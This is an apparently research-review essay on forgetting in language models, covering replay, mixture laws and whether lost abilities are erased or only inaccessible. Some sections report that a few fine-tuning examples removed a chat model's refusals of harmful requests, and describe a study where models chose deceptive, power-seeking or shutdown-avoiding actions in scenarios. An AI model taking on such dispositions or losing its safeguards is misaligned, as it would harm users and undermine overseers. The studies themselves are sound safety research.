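Replay helps most when the later training uses math exercises, which also cause the most damage without it. The mechanism proposed in *A Deafening Silence* could explain this, since a little ordinary text would bring back the tokens that math exercises never use.

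This result is a serious problem for any overwriting ratio based on token counts. In the arXiv case, a developer who didn't use replay would have to train on about 100 times less new text to cut the size-dependent damage fourfold. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens with 1% replay therefore does about as much damage as fine-tuning on 300,000 tokens without it. Two developers could train the same model on the same amount of new text and get very different amounts of forgetting because one of them made 1% of the mixture old data.

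The old text doesn't have to be plentiful, but variety matters. In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens by the time it performed best on the new text. When Bethune and colleagues restricted the supply of old text in longer runs, the model saw the same passages many times, began to memorize them and forgot more of everything else.

### Laws for choosing a mixture

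Continued pretraining uses far more new text than these experiments, and two groups proposed laws in 2024 for choosing its mixture. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights on up to 26 billion tokens, using nine mixtures in each of six fields. Their equation for the loss on old text is

loss = E + A/N^α + B × r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

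where r is the share of old text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of later tokens and the other symbols are newly fitted constants. The last term falls quickly as r rises from zero, so the first bit of replay helps most. A second equation of the same form predicts the loss on new text.

In one example, a developer wants to train a 1.8-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens, mostly chemistry, without raising its old-text loss by more than 3%. The equation gives a mixture with 7.6% old text. When Que and colleagues trained with that mixture, the loss was 2.9445, compared with the predicted 2.9458. The 3% limit is fairly loose, since it lets perplexity rise by about 9%. In the equation, old-text loss also never rises as training gets longer, so the equation can't describe forgetting that builds up over a run.

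Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, look for the critical mixture ratio, the largest share of new text that a model can take without lasting harm. They require the loss on old text to stop rising before training ends and to finish no more than 0.05 above its starting value. Their models were pretrained on 200 billion tokens, then trained on 20 billion tokens of financial and general text.

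| Weights | Largest share of new text | Old text needed |
|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| 940 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% | 52.2% |

These shares of old text are more than 50 times the 1% that worked for Bethune and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the stricter standard, under which a run fails if the old-text loss is still rising even slightly at the end. The critical ratio therefore depends on how long training lasts, and Gu and colleagues predict that longer runs can use more new text because the old-text loss has more time to start falling. They suggest that with unlimited training almost any mixture would pass. That seems too optimistic for a heavily pretrained model, whose old-text loss may level off well above its starting value, as Wang and colleagues found.

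The law from Wang and colleagues also gives a much less favorable estimate of what 1% can do. They multiply the distribution shift by

1 − e^(−3.24 × share of new text)

With these constants, 1% replay reduces the shift by only about 0.1%, 10% replay reduces it by 1.6%, and 50% replay reduces it by 17%. Halving the shift takes about 80% replay. These figures conflict with the fourfold reduction on arXiv papers, even though both groups measured loss on old text.

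The shape of the exponential curve may partly explain the difference in results. It is flattest where there is no replay, so it can't represent a sudden improvement from the first 1%. The experiments also differed a lot. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets that the models saw repeatedly, while Wang and colleagues trained on billions of tokens of varied text. The evidence that 1% replay works is good for short fine-tuning runs of small models, but a developer would be unwise to count on it for long continued pretraining.

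### Text written by the model itself

Most developers of open models don't release their pretraining data, so other people who want to use replay need a substitute. Marek and colleagues had the original model write one. They froze a copy of it, gave it only the marker that starts a text, and let it continue freely. They then trained the new version on

loss = loss on new text + λ × loss on replayed text

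This is equivalent to the earlier objective with λ = p/(1 − p). The second term was either the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

In a simple test, a 2-million-weight model learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting, and addition modulo 1,000, in that order. It lost the earlier skills completely without replay but kept them all when samples it had generated itself were replayed. In a 205-million-weight model fine-tuned on math, replaying self-generated text worked about as well as replaying real pretraining text. Using KL divergence as the replay loss limited forgetting slightly better than using next-token loss, probably because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position instead of relying on a single sampled token.

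These runs used much heavier replay than 1%. The math experiment set λ to 10, which gives old text about 91% of the total weight, while a 1% share corresponds to a λ of about 0.01. The experiment shows that self-generated text can replace stored text, but not that a tiny amount is enough.

The method also worked when Marek and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the start marker, the model still wrote text resembling its pretraining data, such as a medical abstract or a Python program. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science tests. Another model's public pretraining text worked equally well with the KL penalty, but made forgetting worse with the ordinary next-token loss. This is probably because the next-token loss taught the model a second new collection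 of text, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions close to the original ones.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report the opposite on both points. Their models' own samples weren't varied enough to help much, but public web text with the ordinary loss did help. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks. These are averages across the tasks and models:

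| Method | Points lost on older tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| One web passage per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak KL penalty only | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Web text and weak KL penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Using three web passages per example instead of one reduced the loss on older tests only from 5.4 to 4.6 points, and seven worked no better than three. The 14-billion-weight model lost the most, 20.9 points, and still lost 8.5 with one web passage per example. Riemer and colleagues give little detail about how they generated the unsuccessful samples, so the disagreement over self-generated text may be due to how researchers prompt the model.

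The English and Spanish experiments by Marek and colleagues showed that replay can't create spare capacity in a model that has none. Across a wider range of models, however, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

### Replay that nobody planned

A dataset that looks new may contain a lot of old text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with web pages collected after each model's pretraining data ended. Only about 30–40% of the page addresses in these collections had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been collected before, though some of those pages had since changed. The main dataset had 6 billion tokens, equal to between 0.04% and 0.3% of the models' pretraining data, and much of it probably repeated text from that data.

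The averages show almost no forgetting. Across 13 general tests, every model's average stayed within one percentage point of its original score. Five of the six models also improved on questions about news from before their pretraining data ended. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the repeated pages. That is plausible, but they didn't train a comparison model on new pages alone.

They also counted how individual answers changed. The table gives the results for true/false questions about the earlier period, as percentages of all questions.

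| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | +16.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | −2.5 |

About one in six of Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed, even though its total score seems unchanged. Across 191 comparisons from different models and training settings, models lost about 0.6 answers for each additional answer they gained.

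Many of these changes could come from guessing. If a model's true/false accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, the correction from Harmon and colleagues would attribute losses on 14% of questions to chance, more than any model in the table lost. The correction assumes a fresh guess each time, so it would overstate chance losses in a model that tends to repeat its guesses. Some of the gains may also come from handling the true/false format better, since OLMo2-7B improved by 16.7 points on those questions but by only 2.0 on multiple-choice questions about the same period. The item counts therefore show that the model's answers changed much more than the averages suggest, but not how many facts it forgot.

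Training the same model on the same number of tokens, but with no repeated pages, might cause much more forgetting.

### Adjusting replay during training

In a fixed mixture, old text makes up the same share of training whether or not the model is forgetting it. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a schedule from flashcard software to replay individual passages when the model's perplexity on them suggests it is forgetting them. At the larger of two model sizes, this preserved general abilities that declined both without replay and with replay of uniformly chosen passages.

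In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) fill each batch with the highest-scoring passages from the old and new text. An old passage scores highly if the model now predicts it worse than the original model did, and a new passage scores highly if the model predicts it worse than a specialist model already trained on the new text does. At the start, the model has forgotten nothing, so nearly all of the batch is new text. By the end, old text makes up 19–32% of the batch, with more from the subjects that the model is forgetting fastest.

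On legal text, a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model trained this way learned as much as one with a fixed 10% replay share, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. The adaptive method also did better when both methods used the same average amount of replay. However, it takes more computation because it requires training the specialist first and then scoring twice as many passages as the model trains on.

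Thede and colleagues reduced the computation needed to choose replay passages by having a 4-billion-weight Qwen model choose them for a 35-billion-weight one learning German. Without replay, the larger model's general loss rose by 0.483. The chosen passages cut the rise to 0.024, but a fixed 32% share of old data cut it to 0.027, so at that size nearly all the benefit came from replay itself rather than the smaller model's choices.

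## Whether forgotten abilities are erased or only harder to reach

Replay can work with so little old text that it probably isn't teaching the old material again. It may instead keep the model using knowledge that later training would have left in the weights but out of reach. When a model fails a question it used to answer, one of three things may have happened:

- The information is gone from the weights.
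- The information is still there, but the usual prompt no longer brings it out.
- The model still gives the right answer, but in a form that the scoring program rejects.

The easiest possibility to check is that answers were rejected for their form. Researchers can read the answers or add worked examples to the prompt, as Harmon and colleagues did. Telling the other two possibilities apart takes an experiment, and each of the usual experiments has a weakness.

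| Experiment | What a success shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The ability is still in the weights | A failure proves little, because another prompt might work |
| Retrain briefly on some old examples | The model still held old items that return without being retrained | A general skill may simply be learned again |
| Train a simple classifier to read the old information from the model's internal states | The states still contain the information | The model may no longer use it |
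| Return some weights to their old values | Those weight changes did the damage | The old values may bring lost information back with them |

Changing the prompt is the cleanest test when it works, because the weights stay the same. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored abilities that language models seemed to have lost. Kotha and colleagues explain forgetting through implicit inference, in which the model infers the task from the prompt. On this view, fine-tuning can change which task the model infers and leave the ability intact.

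### Facts that return after retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with six facts about each. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, which added a format but no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this training, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

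To test whether the old facts were gone, copies of the model saved throughout training were each retrained for one pass on half of the old questions, then tested on the other half. The facts were invented, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, and a model that had lost the untrained half would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training to 96%. Almost all of the early drop was therefore a loss of access, and only about four points failed to return at the end of training.

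Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They found that the first 150 steps largely undid the weight changes that had taught the model to answer questions. Such a loss of access can be hard to prevent even when it is easy to reverse. Freezing the lowest layers raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

The same study found a similar pattern in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient assistant cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because refusing is one general habit, unlike thousands of unrelated birthdays, and the ten refusals may have taught it afresh. Ruling that out would require showing that the same ten refusals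 don't have a similar effect on a model that had never learned to refuse.

### How old facts can vanish and come back

A model can partly recover old facts without training on them again. Palit and colleagues pretrained a small model on two groups of 2,000 invented people. The answers for the two groups, such as cities and employers, came from separate halves of a list. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

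Their explanation is that questions about different people share most of their wording, so an update for one new fact also moves the internal states for all the others. At first, learning any new fact requires the same change, favoring answers from the second half of the list. This shifts the states for all the old facts in the same direction. Answers from the first half become less likely, but the differences between the states, which distinguish one person's facts from another's, remain.

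In a simplified model, the error shared by all the new facts shifts every internal state with weight α, the similarity between prompts. The error specific to one fact shifts that fact's state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. The simulations use an α of 0.5 and an n of 128, so the shared error has 64 times the weight, and the common shift happens long before the network learns individual facts. Because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, a large common shift leaves too little room for the details it needs once it has learned the new facts, so training reverses the shift. Changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the slow decline.

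Subtracting the common shift from the small model's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, no collapse occurred. The size of the temporary loss therefore depends on both the number of new examples and what they have in common.

Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 real facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts fell and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. One direction is a tiny part of a matrix, so removing it is unlikely to have restored facts that had been erased.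 This is good evidence that steadily falling recall can be mostly a loss of access, although the edit also lowered recall of the new facts and the result comes from only one model.

### A fast loss of behavior and a slow loss of content

In the artificial grammar experiments in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the models quickly stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and predict what should follow. Prompts that contained deleted rules did not get the models to produce them again, so a prompt's failure to restore a behavior is poor evidence that the underlying knowledge has been erased.

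The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, so if the steps keep pushing in the same direction, the distance after t steps is about

η × t

If their directions are random, the steps mostly cancel out and the distance is about

η × √t

Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. At three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, the number of steps it took to lose behavior scaled as 1/η, and the number it took to lose internal representations scaled as 1/η². By this rule, cutting the learning rate tenfold means that losing behavior takes ten times as many steps and losing representations takes a hundred times as many. In a further test that supported the explanation, the researchers changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down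 outputs the model had already suppressed, and the representations still decayed at the same pace.

This complicates using the summed learning rate to measure the amount of later training. Two runs with the same sum, such as 10,000 steps at 0.0001 and 100,000 steps at 0.00001, should change behavior about equally. But the sum of the squared learning rates is ten times larger in the first run, so on this account the first run has gone ten times as far toward losing the underlying content.

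The gap between the two losses may be smaller for ordinary language. The same paper describes a 34-million-weight model pretrained for 100,000 steps on mixed English and French text, then trained on English alone. French nearly disappeared from its output well before step 100, which is 0.1% of the length of pretraining. At step 100, French came back almost immediately once the model saw mixed text again. From step 1,000 onward, relearning French took almost as long as it did for a model that had never seen it. This comes from one fine-tuning run of a very small model, but it shows that content can also be lost early. In Qwen coding models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, the two losses separated clearly for only some of the formatting habits tested.

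### What relearning speed can show

Relearning speed is informative only when compared with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with speech-recognition models in *Lost but not erased*. They trained models on German for 8,400 updates and then switched them to French. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy on German was 25.9%, about the same as when the model received the wrong audio (25.4%).

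When later retrained on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English, so the advantage came mostly from having learned German rather than just any earlier language. Swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model shrank the advantage most. Some of the earlier learning had survived, but saving one seventh of the steps is far from the nearly complete recovery that Zheng and colleagues found. This may be partly because the models had only begun to learn German before the switch.

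Slow relearning doesn't prove that information is gone, either. In the grammar experiments, relearning took longer as training continued, even while a classifier could still read the old information almost perfectly from the model's internal states. The continued training had made the old outputs less and less probable, and reversing that took more steps. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Relearning speed therefore depends on both how strongly training has suppressed a behavior and how much of its content remains.

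### Ruling out the answer format

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) distinguished format errors from loss of ability using a card game in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. They fine-tuned a Llama model under one rule for the value of face cards and also tested it under another. Format errors had stopped falling by checkpoint 50, but accuracy under the other rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, so answers rejected for their format can't explain the decline.

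Reinforcement learning (RL) afterward restored part of the loss. In a broader test, Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six benchmarks outside the training task fell from 55.3 at its best point in supervised fine-tuning to 51.1 at the end, then rose to 54.6 after RL. Some of that rise was new improvement rather than recovery. MMLU-Pro and another knowledge test rose more than four points above their earlier levels, while instruction following, which had fallen from 61.4 to 52.1, recovered only to 52.3.

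### Locating the damage in the weights

*A Deafening Silence* traces much forgetting to the output weights (output embeddings) of tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. To test this, Han and colleagues froze different groups of weights while training on Korean. Freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients prevented 31–51% of the rise in loss on old text in five models, without reducing what they learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the main layers prevented only 0.4–12%. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, collapsed at its usual learning rate, and freezing helped it only at a lower one.

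Han and colleagues also changed one optimizer setting for the output layer to shrink the updates driven by very small gradients. This prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. When they instead removed the drift that the absent tokens shared after training was over, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, because other changes to the same weights had partly compensated for the drift.

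Where in the model forgetting occurs depends on the new data. In two Pythia models trained on English instructions, which bring in little new vocabulary, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%, but the models also learned somewhat less. The dependence on data may also explain why freezing the lowest layers reduced forgetting for Zheng and colleagues but made both learning and forgetting worse in Han and colleagues' Korean test.

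Researchers can also restore weights to their pretrained values after fine-tuning. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions. Models trained on 1,920 questions answered up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. Resetting the most-changed weights, which accounted for up to 90% of the total update, did not reduce accuracy and in some cases improved it by more than 10%. Most of the update was therefore unnecessary for answering these questions. However, restoring pretrained values could have put back facts that the fine-tuned model had lost.

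The best evidence that later training can erase abilities comes from small, heavily pretrained models that Marek and colleagues couldn't teach Spanish without making their English worse, even with a penalty for changing the models' English predictions. If learning Spanish had only made the English harder to reach, the penalty should have let the models learn Spanish and keep their English.

### Why one curve can mislead

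If a fast loss of access and a slow loss of content both raise the same measure of forgetting, a single fitted law describes neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

rise in loss = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−steps/100)) + 0.00001 × steps

where the first part is lost access and the second is lost content.

| Steps | Lost access | Lost content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
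| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

If measured only up to 1,000 steps, the curve would seem to approach a ceiling of about 0.2. A power law drawn through the totals at 1,000 and 10,000 steps would predict 0.43 at 100,000 steps, about a third of the true value. Kalajdzievski's ceiling could also result from measuring over too few steps. Real curves may be even harder to fit, because models sometimes regain access to lost abilities during training.

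Zheng and colleagues' retraining test could separate erased content from content that is only harder to reach. A law fitted to the accuracy after retraining would estimate how fast content is erased, and the gap between the scores with and without retraining would show how much remains in the model but no longer appears in its output.

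## Whether facts, skills, formats and values fade at different rates

Most of the fitted curves track the loss on old text, which averages over everything that helps a model predict that text, including facts, reasoning skills, formatting habits and a sense of how people behave. These could fade at very different speeds without the curve showing it. Researchers have measured forgetting of all four, but mostly in separate experiments with different models, data and metrics.

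### Facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues made an early measurement of how fast a model loses a newly learned fact. They resumed pretraining OLMo-7B from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding passages about invented people, places and institutions. Some passages appeared ten times verbatim, 100 steps apart, and others appeared ten times in different words. The researchers then returned to ordinary pretraining text and tracked the log probability the model gave to phrases that tested the facts.

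Each exposure raised the log probability, and the gain then shrank. The loss between step t₁ and step t₂ after the last exposure was close to

share of gain lost = a × log(t₂/t₁)

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but it is a logarithmic curve, which reaches zero after a finite number of steps. The equation doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Base 10 fits better with their finding that some of the gain was left about 1,000 steps after the last exposure. On that reading, a constant of 0.25 means that a quarter of the gain disappears between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. These are the constants for the copy saved at 500 billion tokens:

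| What the test required | Identical passages | Reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Completing a paraphrase of that sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The ability to combine sentences grew least but also faded most slowly. The difference was modest and disappeared for reworded passages in the copy saved at 1.5 trillion tokens. With a batch size of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the gain would run out dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. All these facts were new to the model, so these rates may not apply to a fact that pretraining had repeated thousands of times.

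How fast a model forgets a fact can depend more on what it learns next than on the fact itself. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. When they taught every fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after training on the last one. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

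In a second experiment, the researchers taught one fact and then ten more, choosing independently whether to use repeated statements or varied examples for each part. When the later facts came as repeated statements, accuracy on the earlier fact was 9.0% if they had taught it by repetition and 7.8% if they had used varied examples. When the later facts came as varied examples, the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%. Changing the style of the later training therefore changed accuracy by about 38 points, compared with less than 4 for the style of the original training.

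In 54 cases where repetition had left the model unable to answer any question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact still retained a median of 69% of its original rise in log probability. The measured decay rate for facts therefore depends on whether the test requires the model to use the fact or only measures the probability it assigns to the statement.

Facts can also fade unevenly within a single run. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models on invented concepts, each with a set of properties and relations, and then on biographies. The models forgot some concepts far more than others, and they tended to forget most the ones they had learned most strongly, although part of that correlation may be an artifact. Learning is the score after the first stage minus the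 score before it, and forgetting is the score after the first stage minus the score after the second. Both include the score after the first stage, so noise in that score makes strongly learned concepts look more forgettable.

Yao and colleagues also taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts before training it on the biographies. Without replay, its accuracy on those facts fell to 1.9%, but replaying the examples for a random 10% of the learned concepts kept it at 60.9%. If the model had remembered only the replayed concepts, accuracy would have been about 12%, so replay must have protected many facts that the model didn't see again. This fits the evidence that much forgetting is a loss of access, though replay may also have helped the model guess plausible answers.

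Experiments by Palit and colleagues support the same conclusion. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed and partly recovered, while recall of the other group barely changed at first. No single decay constant would describe both groups, even though they contained the same kind of fact and were tested in the same model.

### Skills and areas of knowledge

Harmon and colleagues made the broadest comparison of skills and knowledge, testing almost 30 combinations of model and later training. They sorted 12 benchmarks, with close to 100 subdomains, into nine groups. The table gives the share of questions that went from right to wrong, then the share that went from wrong to right, both corrected for lucky guesses.

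| Starting model and later training | Culture | Knowledge | Logic | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 11.7 / 10.8 | 4.8 / 28.9 | 3.3 / 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 18.8 / 2.5 | 15.3 / 6.8 | 2.3 / 11.7 | 1.8 / 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL for reasoning (QwQ-32B) | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
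| Qwen2.5-7B, continued pretraining on code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 10.9 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 9.5 / 9.7 | 7.4 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, continued pretraining on math (Qwen2.5-Math) | 17.8 / 6.9 | 9.8 / 9.9 | 9.8 / 11.9 | 7.5 / 4.3 |

In the first four rows, models lost much more in culture and knowledge than in math and logic, where they gained. This doesn't establish that facts fade and skills don't, because the groups don't cleanly separate facts from skills. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, judging statements about sports and recommending movies. "Knowledge" includes general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about a short text.

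The gains in math and logic are also hard to interpret. Much of the math group comes from MMLU, where the starting models were given worked examples and then had to answer directly, while the instruction-tuned and reasoning models could work through each problem first. This difference alone could have raised scores. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the models making better use of existing knowledge.

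The last two rows avoid this problem because they compare pretrained models under the same procedure. Math no longer has an advantage there, and even Qwen2.5-Math lost more math answers than it gained. It had probably become better at working through problems, which a test of direct answers wouldn't measure. Its heaviest loss was in liberal arts, which includes history, law and psychology. It lost 20.0% of the questions there and gained 1.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder lost only 7.0% in the same group, so the damage to a subject depends heavily on the later text.

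Across four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3 billion to 32 billion weights, total losses were between 6.4% and 8.0% of questions. Because the larger models knew more to begin with, the loss as a share of what each model had known fell from about 13% in the smallest to 9% in the largest.

The two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B have very similar profiles, although one was trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues saw this similarity more widely and grouped the two methods together. But the models' developers used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method.

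The amount and breadth of data seemed to matter when developers started with an instruction-tuned model. Models trained on small sets of reasoning examples forgot between 2.6% and 7.7% of questions overall. With larger sets, the results varied more, from 2.9% for one 32-billion-parameter model trained on a broad mixture to 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning about code.

### Formats and following instructions

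Part of the drop in knowledge test scores comes from forgetting the answer format rather than the facts, as with the coding models that put correct answers inside a program. Some models trained to reason about code also replied with a number when the question required a letter, especially if the answer options were numbers.

The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which developers had tuned with reinforcement learning after its continued pretraining on math. After that tuning, the model no longer correctly answered 21.4% of all questions, or about 43% of those it had known. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so not all of its failures reflect lost knowledge.

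Worked examples in the prompt restored many of the coding models' answers, but they don't always help. Kalajdzievski cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on a task with a strict output format could no longer do other tasks, such as answering questions, even with examples in the prompt. Either the models' tendency to use the new format was too strong for a few examples to overcome, or the training had damaged more than their ability to use other formats.

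Instruction-following can stay low while knowledge scores recover, as in the second pass at the lower learning rate in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. This is evidence that the two change differently over training, but two measurements after the start are too few to estimate a rate for either.

### Refusals and other safety behavior

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but ordinary fine-tuning can make them refuse less often. Kalajdzievski's chat model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning, 16 after fine-tuning on instructions, and 24 after fine-tuning on news articles instead. Because the model initially refused only 32 requests, the uncertainty is large. The 95% ranges for the share of refusals lost are roughly 34–66% after the instructions and 13–42% after the news.

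The same two runs had the opposite effect on reasoning. Fine-tuning on news substantially lowered accuracy on hard science questions, while fine-tuning on instructions, many of which involved reasoning, did much less harm. Kalajdzievski suggests that the instructions made the model more willing to comply with any request, including harmful ones. Skills and safety behavior don't disappear in a fixed order, at least in this model.

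Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, argue that models forget safety training more easily than other skills. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one capability task, then repeated the experiment in the opposite order. They used three tasks of each type, with 2,261 examples per task, and trained for 100 steps at each stage. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark.

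In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more when it came first than the capability task did in that position. The average loss was 17.9 percentage points for safety and 3.8 for capability. But safety scores started above 90%, while one capability task, a set of yes-or-no questions, started at only about 61%, so it could lose only about 11 points before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

Correcting for guessing changes the results for the yes-or-no questions. After training on toxic statements, the model lost 84% of its above-chance score on these questions, close to the 92% loss when the order was reversed. When the questions were paired with the stereotype task instead, the model lost about two thirds of its above-chance score on the questions and less than a third on the stereotype task, which reverses the original ranking. The correction makes little difference to the pairs with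 the other two capability tasks, so Ung and colleagues' conclusion still holds for most of their tests.

The damage to safety training was also uneven. After each of the three capability tasks, the model's ability to recognize toxic statements fell most for statements about the same religious group, by up to 10 points more than the average across groups. An average safety score can therefore greatly understate the loss of protection for particular people.

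Ung and colleagues found that models forgot most on the tasks with the most sharply curved loss. Two of the three safety tasks had unusually sharp curvature, while the third resembled the capability tasks and was forgotten little. This suggests that forgetting depends on how training left the weights, not on whether the task concerns safety.

Harmon and colleagues also found that, in the comparisons that included questions on safety, ethics and truthfulness, losses on these questions were generally close to the overall average. After a small amount of reasoning training, for example, one 7-billion-weight model lost 7.5% of these questions and 7.7% of all questions. But these tests mostly measure whether a model can pick the right answer, and a model could do that while behaving badly in conversation.

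The refusal results are weak evidence about values absorbed from human text. Developers train models to refuse after pretraining, using far less data. Ung and colleagues' safety tasks were even less entrenched, since the model had learned them in the 100 steps just before the capability training. A model could lose either behavior and still keep the sense of fairness or the friendly manner it learned from trillions of tokens of human writing, or it could lose those and still refuse.

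### Dispositions planted in pretraining

A closer test is to change what a model learns about behavior during pretraining, then see whether the difference survives later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion more from a higher-quality mixture. One model received the ordinary text, and another received a version without most discussion of AI. For the other two, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

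Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action typically involved deception, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had based the synthetic documents on about two thirds of the scenarios and kept the rest separate to see whether the effect would generalize. Before any later training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

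| Pretraining text | Scenarios used for the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, followed by preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They were tested again on the scenarios used for the documents, this time with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on well-behaved examples did so 9% of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, but the two gaps are only roughly comparable because the earlier test did not include the instruction.

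After the same later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, although it had been worse before. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for later training to correct. The effect of a disposition learned in pretraining can therefore reverse instead of slowly fading, which a decay rate can't describe.

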